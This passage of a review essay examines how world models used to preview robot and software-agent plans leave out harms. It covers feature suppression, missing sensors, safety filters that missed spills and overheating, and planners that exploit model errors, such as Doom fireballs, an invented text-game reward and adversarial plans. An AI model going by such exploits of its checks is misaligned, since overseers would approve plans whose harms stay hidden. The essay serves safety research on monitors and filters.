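In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the encoder e itself learns by predicting features. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) writes the loss as a distance d(ẑ, z) between the predicted and actual features of a target, and describes the resulting latent state as discarding whatever is not predictable in feature space. Because the targets also come from the learning encoder, training can reduce the loss either by improving the predictor f or by making e encode less of the image. In the extreme case, called collapse, e maps every image to the same constant, which f predicts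 perfectly.

Developers of these models have several ways to prevent collapse, but *MotionJEPA* (2026) stresses that preventing it does not ensure that the representation keeps every factor relevant to the task. A model can produce varied features and still retain only part of the useful information, a problem called feature suppression. One countermeasure is inverse dynamics, which requires the model to also infer the action between two successive latent states. This forces the latent state to encode the action's visible effects. In the warehouse, the cart's movement already reveals the action, so the model could leave the pipe out of the latent state and still infer the action correctly.

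*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) reports a controlled study of another gap, the loss of things that matter to the agent's decisions but are outside its control, such as a forklift with a human driver. The study compares feature prediction with bisimulation, a method that groups situations together when they lead to the same rewards, and finds that the two conflict over exactly these features. A reward signal therefore helps with the forklift, which can block the delivery, but not with the pipe, which can't block it.

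The case for predicting features is that it filters out noise. *VJEPA* (2026) treats an image as a combination of signal and noise, such as camera grain, and shows that a generative loss penalizes a model for failing to capture the noise. Predicting features avoids that penalty. But the task determines what counts as noise. A thin film of coolant on the floor can count as noise because, like camera grain, it is irregular, hard to predict and irrelevant to the delivery.

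According to *Probing the Latent World* (2026), JEPA models have no pixel decoder, so an observer cannot see what the encoder has learned. Adding a decoder afterwards, as in DINO-WM, does not recover information the features have dropped.

### Enough for the task, enough for safety

Wang and colleagues distinguish information that is sufficient for the task from information that is sufficient for safety. Two histories of observations may lead to the same predicted reward and still differ in a variable that an agent needs in order to choose between safe actions. One way to write the condition for the task is

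E[u | z, a] = E[u | h, a] for every action a

where h is the full history of observations and actions. The latent state z is then as good as the whole history for predicting reward. For safety, the same equation has to hold with the cost of harm in place of u, and the equation for reward does not imply it. Wang and colleagues draw the practical conclusion that removing a feature because it is irrelevant to reward is no evidence that it is irrelevant to safety.

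Designers can respond by training the model to predict a safety cost too. SafeDreamer, one of the systems in the survey, evaluates both reward and cost inside a world model. This adds a function to Grimm and colleagues' set, and it works for the hazards that someone has written into the cost. Wang and colleagues caution that meeting such a cost limit does not show that the cost covers every relevant harm. Methods that penalize side effects in general, without a list of hazards, need a state description detailed enough to include those effects.

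### Sensors, data, horizon and scope

A better loss cannot recover information the sensors never delivered, such as the presence of the buried pipe. Sensors that cover the right place can also give the model a wrong starting state. Wang and colleagues point to observations that arrive late, and to several sensors whose readings come from slightly different moments and together describe a state that never existed. If the warehouse camera's last frame is two seconds old and a person has since stepped into the aisle, the rollout starts from an empty aisle, even if f predicts everything else correctly. Memory helps with objects that are temporarily out of view, but it adds errors when the model loses an earlier observation or keeps a pallet's old position after the pallet has moved.

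Gaps in the training data cause a different kind of omission. According to Wang and colleagues, the data need to include the consequences of a particular action in a particular state, and a large, visually varied dataset may not. A thousand hours of light carts rolling over floor plates do not show what a heavy cart would do to them. If the people who recorded the data were careful, they rarely broke anything, so the harms a reviewer most needs to see are likely to be the rarest events in the recordings. Zhou and colleagues say their model is independent of any one task only if the data have sufficient coverage. Conditions can also change after the recording ends, for example when a plate rusts, and a good fit to old data is not evidence that the model will predict correctly under the new conditions.

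A preview leaves out anything that happens after its last step. MuZero trains on five imagined steps, and DreamerV3 imagines 16 steps ahead when it trains its policy. Both, like TD-MPC2, also use a learned value, a single estimate of all the reward that comes after the last step. A coolant leak that begins an hour after the haul therefore enters the calculation only if it eventually reduces reward. Even then, discounting makes its effect small. With DreamerV3's factor of 0.997 per step, a loss 1,000 steps away counts for about 5% of its size. Running the model for longer lets errors accumulate from step to step, but developers who shorten rollouts to keep them accurate also leave out late harms.

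Finally, world models are usually built to cover physical events. Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that the unforeseen consequences of AI actions fall on the human social world as much as on the physical one, and that a model used as a safeguard has to cover both. His draft includes no measurements to support this, but cases are easy to find. If the robot's new route blocks the only aisle a colleague in a wheelchair can use, a perfect physical simulation will show the cart in the aisle but not how it affects the colleague.

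### A world model for software

World models can also preview consequences for software agents, and the documentation for one such model describes what it leaves out. *CWM* (2025) is Meta's report on Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter language model trained partly to predict what a Python program does line by line. In the training traces, the action is a line of code, and the observation is the contents of the function's local variables before and after that line runs. The report states that the traces "disregard global variables and external side effects", and that Meta used the same tracing tool and format for all the other execution traces. The functions alone number more than 120 million.

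A line such as `shutil.rmtree(backup_folder)` deletes a folder and everything in it but leaves the local variables unchanged. The trace format replaces unchanged values with an ellipsis, so this line would look the same in the trace as a line that does nothing. The omission is deliberate and reasonable for Meta's purpose of improving the model's understanding of code. But someone who used such a trace to preview a script would see the variables change correctly at every step and see nothing about the files.

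Code World Model was also trained on other data, which partly fill the gap. An agent worked on 3 million software tasks, creating and editing files and running shell commands, and the model learned to predict both the agent's actions and the environment's responses. Some external effects appear in those responses, but others don't, because many commands, including the usual one for deleting a file, print nothing when they succeed. The Meta team also excluded a random half of the observations from the loss because they showed little variety. The model can still draw on ordinary text about what `rmtree` does, so it may well answer correctly if asked, but the traces did not train it to include deleted files in its account of what happened.

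### How far broad training helps

The omissions above are worst in models that learned one task from little data, but the newest models are broader. *V-JEPA 2* describes an encoder with up to 1 billion parameters that learned from more than 1 million hours of video, with no reward and no particular task. Such a model has probably learned about many things that no warehouse planner needs, such as spilled liquids, sagging boards and people who trip. DINO-WM, which has to work with any goal image the user supplies, gains from breadth in a similar way. Zhou and colleagues report that its success rates on their hardest tasks improved on earlier work by 45% on average. Grimm and colleagues' theorem offers one reason to expect breadth to help with side effects too. The more different goals a model has to serve, the less it can leave out, and a side effect of pursuing one goal may be exactly the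 change another goal requires.

This is a good reason to prefer broad models for previews, but their scores leave plenty of room for error. The survey *World Models* (2026) cites 77.3% accuracy for V-JEPA 2 at recognizing motions in short clips, and a score of 39.7 at anticipating the next action in kitchen videos, where a prediction counts as correct if the right action is among the model's top five. Both were leading results. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can predict what would happen if somebody took a proposed action, which is what a preview has to show.

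Wang and colleagues credit models that generate realistic video with covering a broad range of scenes and producing output that people can inspect, but they also warn that a plausible picture can have the wrong physics or causes behind it. The Pong experiments showed this on a small scale when the game frames were clean but the ball reversed for no reason. Those models had between roughly 10 million and 220 million parameters, and Lu and colleagues leave open whether larger ones behave the same way.

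Broad training data also benefits some parts of a system sooner than others. In V-JEPA 2-AC, the encoder learned from a million hours of video, while a separate network learned to predict the results of the robot's own actions from 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. A warehouse model built the same way might represent floor plates, pipes and puddles very well and still have to learn what its own cart does to a plate from a small set of hauls. Weight would be a particular problem, because a loaded cart can look the same on camera whether it carries 50 kilograms or 500.

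## Experiments in which the model missed the hazard

Like the loaded cart, an opaque bottle looks the same on camera whether it is full or empty. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) used such a bottle and a pan of wax to test whether a world model's predictions could keep a real robot arm from causing spills and overheating. In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) ran a related test on small simulated systems, where the true consequence of every action was available for comparison.

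In both studies, a program rather than a human reviewer checks the model's predictions and blocks an action if the predicted outcome is unsafe. The results therefore measure how often the prediction omits the harm, not how often people would miss it in a preview. Any video made from a prediction that omits the harm would omit it too.

### Wax and rice

Kim and colleagues distinguish two kinds of gap. In an estimation gap, the observations don't show whether the system is currently violating a safety constraint. In a prediction gap, the observations show a violation once it has happened but don't allow the model to predict it.

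Kim and colleagues also explain why a learned model handles such gaps worse than older robot software. When an engineer chooses the state variables, a variable that no sensor measures is a known unknown, and the software can track a range of possible values for it. A learned model gets its variables from the data, so if the data contain no information about temperature, the latent state may not represent it. Kim and colleagues call this an unknown unknown.

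Kim and colleagues' wax experiment shows an estimation gap. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hot plate, and the wax was not to exceed 72°C. They trained a Dreamer-type world model on 180 recordings of a person steering the arm up and down. Inside that model they trained a safety filter, a program that checks each proposed action and takes control when it predicts harm. The arm's ordinary controller kept the pan on the plate, so the wax would overheat unless the filter lifted the pan.

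With only a color camera, the filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, which shows temperature directly, it lifted the pan in all 20. The color-only filter often took control while the wax was still below the limit, but then left the pan where it was, because its world model had not learned how lifting affects temperature. In one recording that Kim and colleagues held back from training, the arm lifts the pan to safety. The color-only model predicted the visual changes correctly but still predicted overheating. A video of that rollout would have looked right, because a color image doesn't show temperature.

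The 85% does not estimate how often reviewers would fail, because anyone who saw a pan on a hot plate would know that the wax was getting hotter.

General knowledge helps less with the rice experiment, which shows a prediction gap. The arm tilted an opaque bottle over a plate, and the bottle was empty in half of the 650 training recordings. A pour counted as a spill if more than five grains were visible on the plate. The world model, built in the style of DINO-WM, predicted the next 16 steps of the proposed motion, and a classifier estimated the probability of failure in each predicted state. Kim and colleagues then had the arm pour from a full bottle 50 times with the filter switched off, and checked what the model had predicted just before each spill.

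The camera-only model gave a spill less than a 20% chance for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also received readings from a touch sensor on the gripper's finger did so for only one sequence. The missing touch data explains only part of the camera-only model's error. Half the bottles in training were full, so a well-calibrated model without touch should put the chance of a spill near 50%, not below 20%, for any tilt that would certainly empty a full bottle. Previews of most of the pours that spilled would probably have shown a clean plate, and a reviewer who hadn't been told what was in the bottle would have had no reason to object.

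### The vehicle that stays on the hot plate

Kim and colleagues also built a simulation in which the missing variable is heat. A small vehicle can drive in and out of a hot disk, warming up inside it and cooling down outside. The vehicle counts as unsafe when its heat passes 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The infrared image always shows the heat, but the color image shows that the vehicle is burnt only after it has overheated and left the disk.

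Each trial starts with a cool vehicle standing inside the disk, so the safe course is to drive out at once. The filter with both images does this, but the camera-only filter stops the vehicle inside the disk, where it overheats. In the camera-only training data, signs of damage appear only when vehicles leave, so staying looks like the safe choice.

The preview of staying would show an unharmed vehicle throughout. Previews of leaving would sometimes show a burnt one, because the model can't tell from the color images how hot the vehicle is. A reviewer who compared the videos without knowing about the disk would prefer the plan that causes the harm.

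### Measuring what the sensors reveal

Kim and colleagues propose a way to detect an estimation gap before anyone deploys the system. It uses mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells about another:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Y is the safety label (safe or unsafe) and X is the observation. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before looking at X, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty after. Dividing I(Y; X) by H(Y) gives a score between 0, when the observation gives no information about safety, and 1, when it determines the label. Since H(Y | X) is hard to compute, Kim and colleagues train a simple classifier on the output of the world model's encoder and use its prediction error instead. A poor classifier can only make this error larger, so the score is a lower estimate of the true one. The score also depends on the encoder, which may have discarded information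 that the sensor recorded.

For the wax, the score was 0.221 with color images, 0.801 with infrared images and 0.853 with both. The classifier's accuracy differed much less, at 87.0% for color and 96.9% for infrared. Accuracy is misleading here because most moments are safe. If nine images in ten show safe wax, a classifier that always answers "safe" is 90% accurate but detects no hazards.

For the rice, color images scored a nearly perfect 0.962 on mutual information with the current label, because spilled grains are easy to see. Yet the camera-only model foresaw fewer than half of the spills, a prediction gap that this measure cannot detect. Kim and colleagues therefore add another test, in which the world model observes three steps and predicts the next 16 without further observations. They then compare its predicted safety labels with the real ones.

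On this test, the camera-only rice model got 98.2% of the labels right and the model with touch got 98.5%. Where they disagreed, the camera-only model was right about 25% of the time and the model with touch about 75%. Someone who approved the camera-only model for previews based on its overall accuracy would not have learned that it failed to predict most spills from a full bottle.

### What the remedies cost

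Kim and colleagues tried to solve the wax problem without putting an infrared camera on the robot, which would be the obvious remedy but would cost more to deploy. Their model receives only color images but is trained to reconstruct both the color and the infrared images. Using a filter built on this model, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

This model still cannot determine how hot the wax is. Its mutual-information score was 0.15, no better than before, because the color images contain no more information. It does seem to have learned more about the effects of actions, namely that lifting the pan lowers the risk, although Kim and colleagues could not separate the effect of a better latent state from that of better predictions. The filter compensates by taking over early and at inconsistent times. On the brightness scale of the infrared images, where overheating begins at 0.75,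 it took over at 0.52 on average, with a wide spread, while the filter with a real infrared camera took over at 0.70. Taking over this early would often leave the wax unmelted.

Somebody also has to know in advance that temperature matters and record it. If the system decoded the model's infrared predictions for a reviewer, the picture would look like a measurement, although the model guessed it from color images. A warehouse model trained with strain gauges on the floor plates might likewise learn that heavy loads bend thin plates, yet still be unable to infer from the camera how heavy a particular load is.

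For the rice, Kim and colleagues changed how cautiously the robot uses the model, not the model itself. The filter allows a pour only if the predicted probability of a spill stays below a threshold, which they set by conformal calibration on recorded failures. For each of the 50 spills, they noted the highest probability the model had predicted in advance, then chose a threshold low enough that only about 12% of spills would fall below it. This gave a threshold of 0.24 for the model with touch. The camera-only model had given many real spills very low probabilities, so its threshold had to be 0.02.

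Both filters then allowed 14% of pours from a full bottle, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed 60% of pours and the camera-only filter allowed 18%. So the camera-only filter became about as safe as the other one by blocking most pours, including harmless ones.

Approval by the camera-only filter is also weak evidence that the bottle is empty. The filter approved 7 of 50 pours from full bottles and 9 of 50 from empty ones, a difference that could easily be chance. If half of all bottles are full, its approval lowers the probability of a full bottle from 50% to 44%. With touch, approval lowers it to 19%. As with the two warehouses, the camera-only filter's extra caution did not help it distinguish full bottles from empty ones.

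The guarantee limits the share of spills that get approved, but it does not directly limit the share of approved pours that end in a spill. It also assumes that future cases resemble the recorded ones, and it requires recorded harms. Spilling rice 50 times is easy, but nobody will crack 50 coolant pipes to set a threshold.

### A block the camera saw and the model dropped

An average also may not show which harms a calibrated filter misses. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this in a simulation where a planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze toward a goal. Each episode places one block somewhere in the maze, where the camera can see it, and touching the block or a wall counts as a harm. When the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes.

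Mootz and colleagues compared three filters, all calibrated to accept about 2% of harmful actions. The first reads the latent state of a world model that learned by predicting its own features. The second reads a world model of the same kind that was also trained to predict the safety labels. The third uses a separate encoder that learned from the safety labels alone and leaves the world model unchanged. The researchers also made 600 pairs of scenes in which the ball, goal and action are identical but the block's position differs, making the action harmful in one scene and safe in the other.

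| What the filter reads | All harmful actions accepted | Harmful actions accepted when the block causes the harm | Scene pairs judged correctly | Safe actions refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The world model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 0% | 30.2% |
| A world model also trained on safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 10% | 31.8% |
| A separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 86% | 16.1% |

The plain world model's filter met its 2% target with an average of 1.8%, but it accepted 15.3% of the actions that hit the block. The average was low because the filter did well at avoiding the walls, which requires only the ball's position and speed, and the model receives both directly. An operator who saw only the average would not know that the filter accepted actions that hit the block about eight times as often.

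The filter judged none of the 600 pairs correctly. It refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. The latent states of two paired scenes were almost identical, tens of thousands of times closer together than those of unrelated scenes. A decoder working from them would have almost no information about where to draw the block, even though the camera had recorded it. The training included inverse dynamics, the countermeasure that makes a model infer its own action, but this did not keep the block in the latent state.

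Adding safety labels to the world model's training helped less than the argument that a model keeps what its loss rewards might suggest. Mootz and colleagues tried only one weighting of the labels in one training run, so a stronger weighting might do better. The separate encoder did well, but in a system with previews, the filter would refuse some plans because of a block that the video, generated from the world model, does not show.

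They also measure how much caution a given latent state forces on a filter. They group similar latent states and actions into cells. If a cell contains a harmful action, a filter with one verdict per cell can refuse that action only by refusing everything in the cell. With aⱼ safe actions and bⱼ harmful ones in cell j, the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter must refuse to accept no recorded harm is

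D₀ = (sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells)

This share, which they call the overlap, was 96–97% for the plain world model and 44–46% for the separate encoder. It depends on cell size: doubling the number of latent groups lowered it to 84–86% and 37%, respectively. A trained filter can make finer distinctions than whole cells, which explains why the plain model's filter refused 30% of safe actions rather than 96%.

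The plain model's filter cut the share of the planner's episodes ending at the block from 11% to 3%, but the ball reached only 39% of reachable goals, compared with 72% with no filter. The filter with the separate encoder cut block contacts to 1% with no loss of goals. These results come from one maze. The 2% guarantee covers the random actions in the recorded data, and Mootz and colleagues leave the actions a planner proposes to future work.

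### Missed harms when the model has every variable

Madapathi's study removes the problem of missing variables almost entirely, and the planner still misses harms. It begins with the example of a software agent that runs a database migration. The migration is valid and does what the user asked, but it also silently removes a constraint on which other services depend. The experiments do not involve databases or language models. They use synthetic systems of 10 or 20 numbers, in which each number at the next step depends on a few others:

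zᵢ(t+1) = tanh(Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ zⱼ(t)) + noise

The weights W define a graph of which variable affects which. An action sets one variable to a chosen value, and its effects spread through the graph. The model observes every variable, with some noise.

In each episode the planner simulates six candidate actions for three steps each. It discards any action predicted to push a designated safety variable over a limit, then picks the remaining action that best serves the goal. If none remain, it defers. The planner thus works like a reviewer who never misreads a preview and knows exactly which variable to watch. The safety variable is the one with the most direct and indirect causes, so the harm is usually indirect. A quarter of the episodes contain no safe action, and in those deferring is correct.

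Madapathi compares each planner with two reference points. The oracle simulates the true system, though it starts from the same noisy observation and cannot foresee random noise, and it still chose a harmful action in 3.7% to 16% of episodes. The no-model planner predicts that nothing will change, and its rate was 27% to 39%. The measure for every other planner is its position between the two:

excess violations = (v − v_oracle) / (v_no-model − v_oracle)

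Here v is the share of episodes in which the planner's choice caused harm. A score of 0 matches the oracle, and 1 matches a planner that ignores consequences. In the first 10-variable system, for example, v was 3.7% for the oracle, 37.7% for the no-model planner and 7.6% for the best-structured model, so that model's score was (7.6 − 3.7) / (37.7 − 3.7), or about 0.11. The table shows averages over five systems with 10 variables and two with 20.

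| Model used by the planner | Excess violations, 10 variables | Excess violations, 20 variables |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal model given the true graph | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Causal model that learns the graph over observed variables | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Best model without causal structure | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Causal model over learned latent variables | 0.68 | 0.90 |

The learned causal model found the exact graph in all 15 runs on the 10-variable systems, but its planner still fell short of the oracle by a quarter of the gap between the oracle and no model. Madapathi attributes this shortfall to the noisy starting point and to errors in the effect sizes, which the model learns from noisy data. In the warehouse example, the model would correctly include the links from heavy loads to bent plates and from bent plates to pressure on pipes, but would sometimes get the amount of bending wrong.

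The causal model had a modest advantage over the other models on the 10-variable systems. It was safer than the best of them in only 8 of 15 paired runs, which Madapathi treats as noise. The advantage was clearer for actions that set two variables at once, which never occurred in training. The scores for those actions were 0.18 and 0.28.

The failure with latent variables matters more for previews, because most world models for robots work on latent states. In this version, an encoder turns the observations into learned variables, and the planner applies an action on observed variable 3 to latent variable 3, although nothing in training ensures that the two correspond. On the 10-variable systems, the model still predicted a single step about as well as competing models, because the decoder could compensate for the mismatch. Over three steps, its errors grew and its planner chose many harmful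 actions. When Madapathi overwrote the affected observed variables with their known values instead, the score fell from 0.68 to 0.34. Good one-step predictions are therefore weak evidence that a longer preview can be trusted.

The study also withdraws the main result of its first version, which reported that the causal model reduced violations 36-fold compared with a Transformer, from 18% to 0.5%. Madapathi reran the code and found that the model had learned an empty graph in every run, so it predicted no indirect effects. The first version described the graph as nearly correct because its error was 8 edges, but the true graph has only 8 edges.

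The task had not exposed this because its harmful actions set the safety variable directly, to values outside the training range. A planner could pass just by predicting that setting a variable to 2 makes it about 2. When Madapathi moved the harmful values inside the range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%. Any test of a preview system can have the same flaw if its harms are the immediate results of the proposed action. In the warehouse, such a test would include collisions with the cart but leave out the plate and the pipe.

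Madapathi released the code and the results of every run. However, the study has a single author, and its systems follow the same kind of equations as the causal model, which Madapathi calls the most favorable setting for that model. The study did not test whether the causal model's advantage holds when it observes only some of the variables, the condition in which Kim and colleagues found the largest failures.

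### Checks on robot arms and software agents

Other work from 2026 measures how much a prediction-based check misses in more realistic tasks. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an automated version of a preview. Before a robot arm moves, a video model generates low-resolution frames of the expected outcome. A small network takes these frames, the current camera views and the planned commands as input, and makes the arm retreat if it predicts a harm. Shan and colleagues trained the network on about 25,000 short recordings, labeled by whether something actually collided, fell or came too close to a person's hand or an animal.

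In simulation, the check reduced the share of trials with a harm from 27.0% to 10.8%, a drop of roughly 60%, without lowering the rate of completed tasks. The simulated trials used tasks that the network had trained on and kinds of harm that the recordings covered. On a real arm with staged hazards, the check reduced harmful trials from 43 to 6 out of 60. These totals combine harms missing from the imagined frames with harms that the network failed to recognize in them. The two failures would call for different remedies if a human reviewed the frames.

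The world can also change after training. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) simulates a car that enters a slippery patch and moves 1.5 times as fast as its world model predicts. Existing safety filters did not stop it from hitting an obstacle. An ensemble of models was supposed to reveal such errors through disagreement between its predictions, but the predictions still agreed.

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents built on language models read text predictions about their own actions. A model describes the likely consequences of a proposed action and names any rules the action would break, and the agent may then revise it. On digital office tasks, agents that consulted the predictions changed their action in 88% to 95% of cases, depending on the model. The rate of safety improvement,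 which uses a different denominator, ranged from 0% to 20%. Adherence to the safety rules rose for two of the four agents and fell for the other two. It rose for all four when the prediction could block an action, but the agents then used about six times as much text, and three of the four completed fewer tasks.

The predictions had the same weakness that accuracy hid in the wax and rice tests. Zhao and colleagues checked seven prediction models against recorded runs and found that a model could be fairly accurate while missing many of the risky steps, because most steps are safe. Performance often dropped for steps further in the future. Some of the safety gains remained when they deliberately corrupted the predictions, so part of the benefit came from receiving a prediction, regardless of its content. Even after Zhao and colleagues verified the predicted result of an individual action in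 a sandbox, agents went on to break safety rules later in the same task.

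## How the search for good plans can favor hidden harms

The calculation treated the 1,000 plans as a random sample of what the robot might do. In practice, the reviewer sees only the planner's highest-scoring plan. If the score drops whenever the model predicts a collision, the search removes many of the visible harms before the reviewer sees anything.

In the same example, 100 of 1,000 plans are harmful and the model predicts the harm in 70 of them. If the planner discards 60 of those 70, the remaining 940 plans include 40 harmful ones, and the previews show the harm in only 10. The previews now show 25% of the harms, down from 70%. Reviewers who catch 9 of the 10 lower the rate of harm from 4.3% to 3.3%. That is slightly better than the earlier 3.9%, but the review now accounts for little of the reduction.

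So far the search has only removed visible harms. It can also make hidden harms more likely, because the planner may pick plans that the model overrates, raise its score by damaging something the model does not represent, or adapt to reviewers who approve plans whose harms they cannot see.

### Plans that the model overrates

Write a plan's displayed score d as its true value t plus the model's error e:

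d = t + e

The planner picks the plan with the highest predicted score d, which is the sum of the plan's true value t and the prediction error e. The chosen plan therefore tends to be high in both t and e. If t and e are independent and normally distributed with equal variances, then on average half of the chosen plan's lead over the average plan is error. With unequal variances, the error's share of the lead is Var(e) / (Var(t) + Var(e)), so it falls to a tenth if the errors have one ninth of the variance of the true values. An error that raises every plan's score by the same amount changes neither the choice of plan nor its lead.

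Searching for good plans can turn harmless inaccuracy into a hidden harm. Suppose the warehouse model does represent floor plates, and overestimates their strength as often as it underestimates it. Routes over plates whose strength it underestimates get low scores and drop out, while routes over plates whose strength it overestimates remain candidates. The errors that reach the reviewer are therefore mostly dangerous overestimates, and the previews show those plates holding.

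*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an early example of this problem, in which an agent was trained to dodge fireballs in a learned copy of the video game Doom. The agent discovered a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing during some rollouts, and it could extinguish fireballs as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy fails in the real game because it leads the agent into situations far from the training data, where the model is wrong. Their companion paper, *World Models* (2018), reports that making the model's predictions more random made its flaws harder to exploit.

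A more systematic remedy was pessimism. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train a policy on recorded data and subtract a penalty from the predicted reward r:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here u estimates how uncertain the model is about the result of action a in state s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Yu and colleagues prove that, under assumptions including that u is large enough to cover the model's real error, the resulting policy does about as well as any policy that stays where the uncertainty is small. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that u typically measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data, by how much several models trained on the available data disagree. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), the original MOPO experiments tried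 only an estimate of the uncertainty that comes from chance in the world. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies an epistemic version of the method to real robots.

This kind of penalty works only if u is large where the model is wrong. The ensemble that Cao and Bansal tested on a slippery road agreed on a wrong prediction. Models that all lack a variable for pipes will also agree, so u does not rise when the route crosses a pipe.

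### What longer searches do

If errors are equally large everywhere, as the formula for the winner's lead assumes, a longer search still finds a better plan on average, though the improvement is smaller than the scores suggest. But a planner such as the cross-entropy method shifts its sampling toward plans that scored well, which may lead it to plans for which the model has little data and larger errors. Searching longer can then produce a worse plan.

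Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this by running a planner for 30 rounds and executing its current plan in a simulator after each one. In one task, a planner using DINO-WM had to move an agent through a door between two rooms. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the model's predicted cost for the plan kept falling. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that the plan from at least one round had solved. When they extended the search to 60 rounds, success fell to 28%.

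They repeated the test on thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan lost between 14% and 68% of the problems solved earlier in the search. The other six lost at most 8%, and two lost none. So the effect is common in these small simulated tasks, but a long search does not always cause it.

A reviewer would have had trouble spotting the failures, because a preview of a failing plan would probably have shown an ordinary scene with the goal reached. In the two-room task, the predicted end of every failing plan but one was as close to the training data as a real camera frame is. In a task with a robot arm and a cube, this was true of 95% of failing plans. Tian and colleagues also tried to tell failing plans from working ones using scores computed from the prediction alone. The best of these reached 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

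In the two-room task, the cause was a flaw in the data. The recorded positions moved half as far as the agent did in the images, so the model underestimated how far an action would carry the agent, and the planner favored oversized actions as a result. Correcting the positions and retraining raised success from 39% to 82%. With the uncorrected data, penalizing plans whose actions did not match the movement in the model's predictions raised it to 76%. Penalizing disagreement among five models raised it to 61%.

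Planning again after the first attempt also helped. When the system stopped each search after ten rounds and could make a second plan, 88% of attempts succeeded without any penalty. A second plan can bring a lost cart to the right bay, but it can't undo damage such as a cracked pipe.

More search is sometimes the right response when a plan fails. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the planner's choice with a solution already known to work. The search is at fault if the model gives the known solution a lower cost, and the scoring is at fault if the failing plan has the lower cost. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block, the known solution had the lower cost in 17 of 20 failures. In Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, it never did. One plan for opening a door scored better than the known solution, and the decoded prediction showed the door opening, but in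 the simulator the door stayed half open.

The cost measure itself was sound in Metaworld. On the same scale from guessing to perfect, it separated successes from failures at 0.94 when applied to the simulator's images, but at 0.54 when applied to the model's predicted images. The cause of failure can change even when the task stays the same. When Jia and colleagues lowered the numerical precision of the models in the block task, the failures there became scoring failures.

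Jia and colleagues also bound the average loss from choosing by predicted cost. If the errors have a typical size σ and are unrelated to the real costs, and the N candidates are fixed in advance, the average loss compared with the best candidate is at most 2σ√(2 ln N). This bound is proportional to σ, and it rises from 4.3σ to 7.4σ when the number of candidates goes from 10 to 1,000. Planners that adapt their candidates as they search violate the assumption that candidates are fixed, so Jia and colleagues treat the bound as a prediction to test, not a guarantee.

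### An invented reward in a text game

Language models that simulate an environment can make up the score. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) had one language model act as both the player and the world model in *Detective*, a text-adventure game. In a closet, the player chose to do something silly and danced. The world model output a message that dancing was impossible there, then a notice that the score had gone up by ten points. The player concluded that amusing actions earn points and tried singing next.

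Gou and colleagues used such rollouts to train a model to keep what it had learned from earlier attempts at the game. Training on rollouts of up to 100 decisions inside the world model kept 19% of the gain. Rollouts with a single response from the world model kept 68%, and training without any world model kept 87%. In one of the five games, however, the short rollouts did better than no world model. The closet scene illustrates the error, but Gou and colleagues point out that it does not show how often such errors happen.

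A reviewer who read this rollout could have caught the mistake, because the refusal and the points appear side by side. A planner that adds up rewards would count only the ten points. Even a small false reward can mislead a planner. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which a proxy reward differs from the true one at a single state, an intermediate step toward the goal. The proxy reward there is one twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal. Reaching the goal sends the agent back to a long stretch without reward, so the policy with the highest average proxy reward stays at the intermediate state forever.

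### Damage that rises with the score

A model can also be right about everything it represents and still lead the planner to harm. Suppose the displayed score is exactly correct about the delivery, and that damage the model has no variable for rises with it:

damage = 0.5 × score + noise

Both quantities are measured relative to the average plan, in standard deviations of the score. The noise is unrelated to the score, so it averages out, and the winning plan's expected damage is half its expected score. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the results are as follows.

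| Plans compared | Expected score of the best plan | Expected damage, 0.5 per unit of score | Expected damage, no relation to score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0 |

The preview of the best of 1,000 plans shows a better delivery than the preview of the best of 10, but it doesn't show that the expected damage has doubled. Whether the extra search was worthwhile depends on how bad the damage is. If a unit of damage is as bad as a unit of score is good, the best of 1,000 is still 1.62 better than a plan picked at random. If damage is three times as bad, it is 1.62 worse than a plan picked at random.

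If damage is unrelated to a plan's score, searching longer doesn't change the damage on average. In the warehouse, the relation depends on where the pipes run. If the engineers laid them along the straightest lines between the halls, the shortest routes will cross the most plates, and a planner that scores routes on speed will favor those routes. If they laid the pipes around the edges, short routes may cross fewer plates than long ones, and a longer search would protect the pipes.

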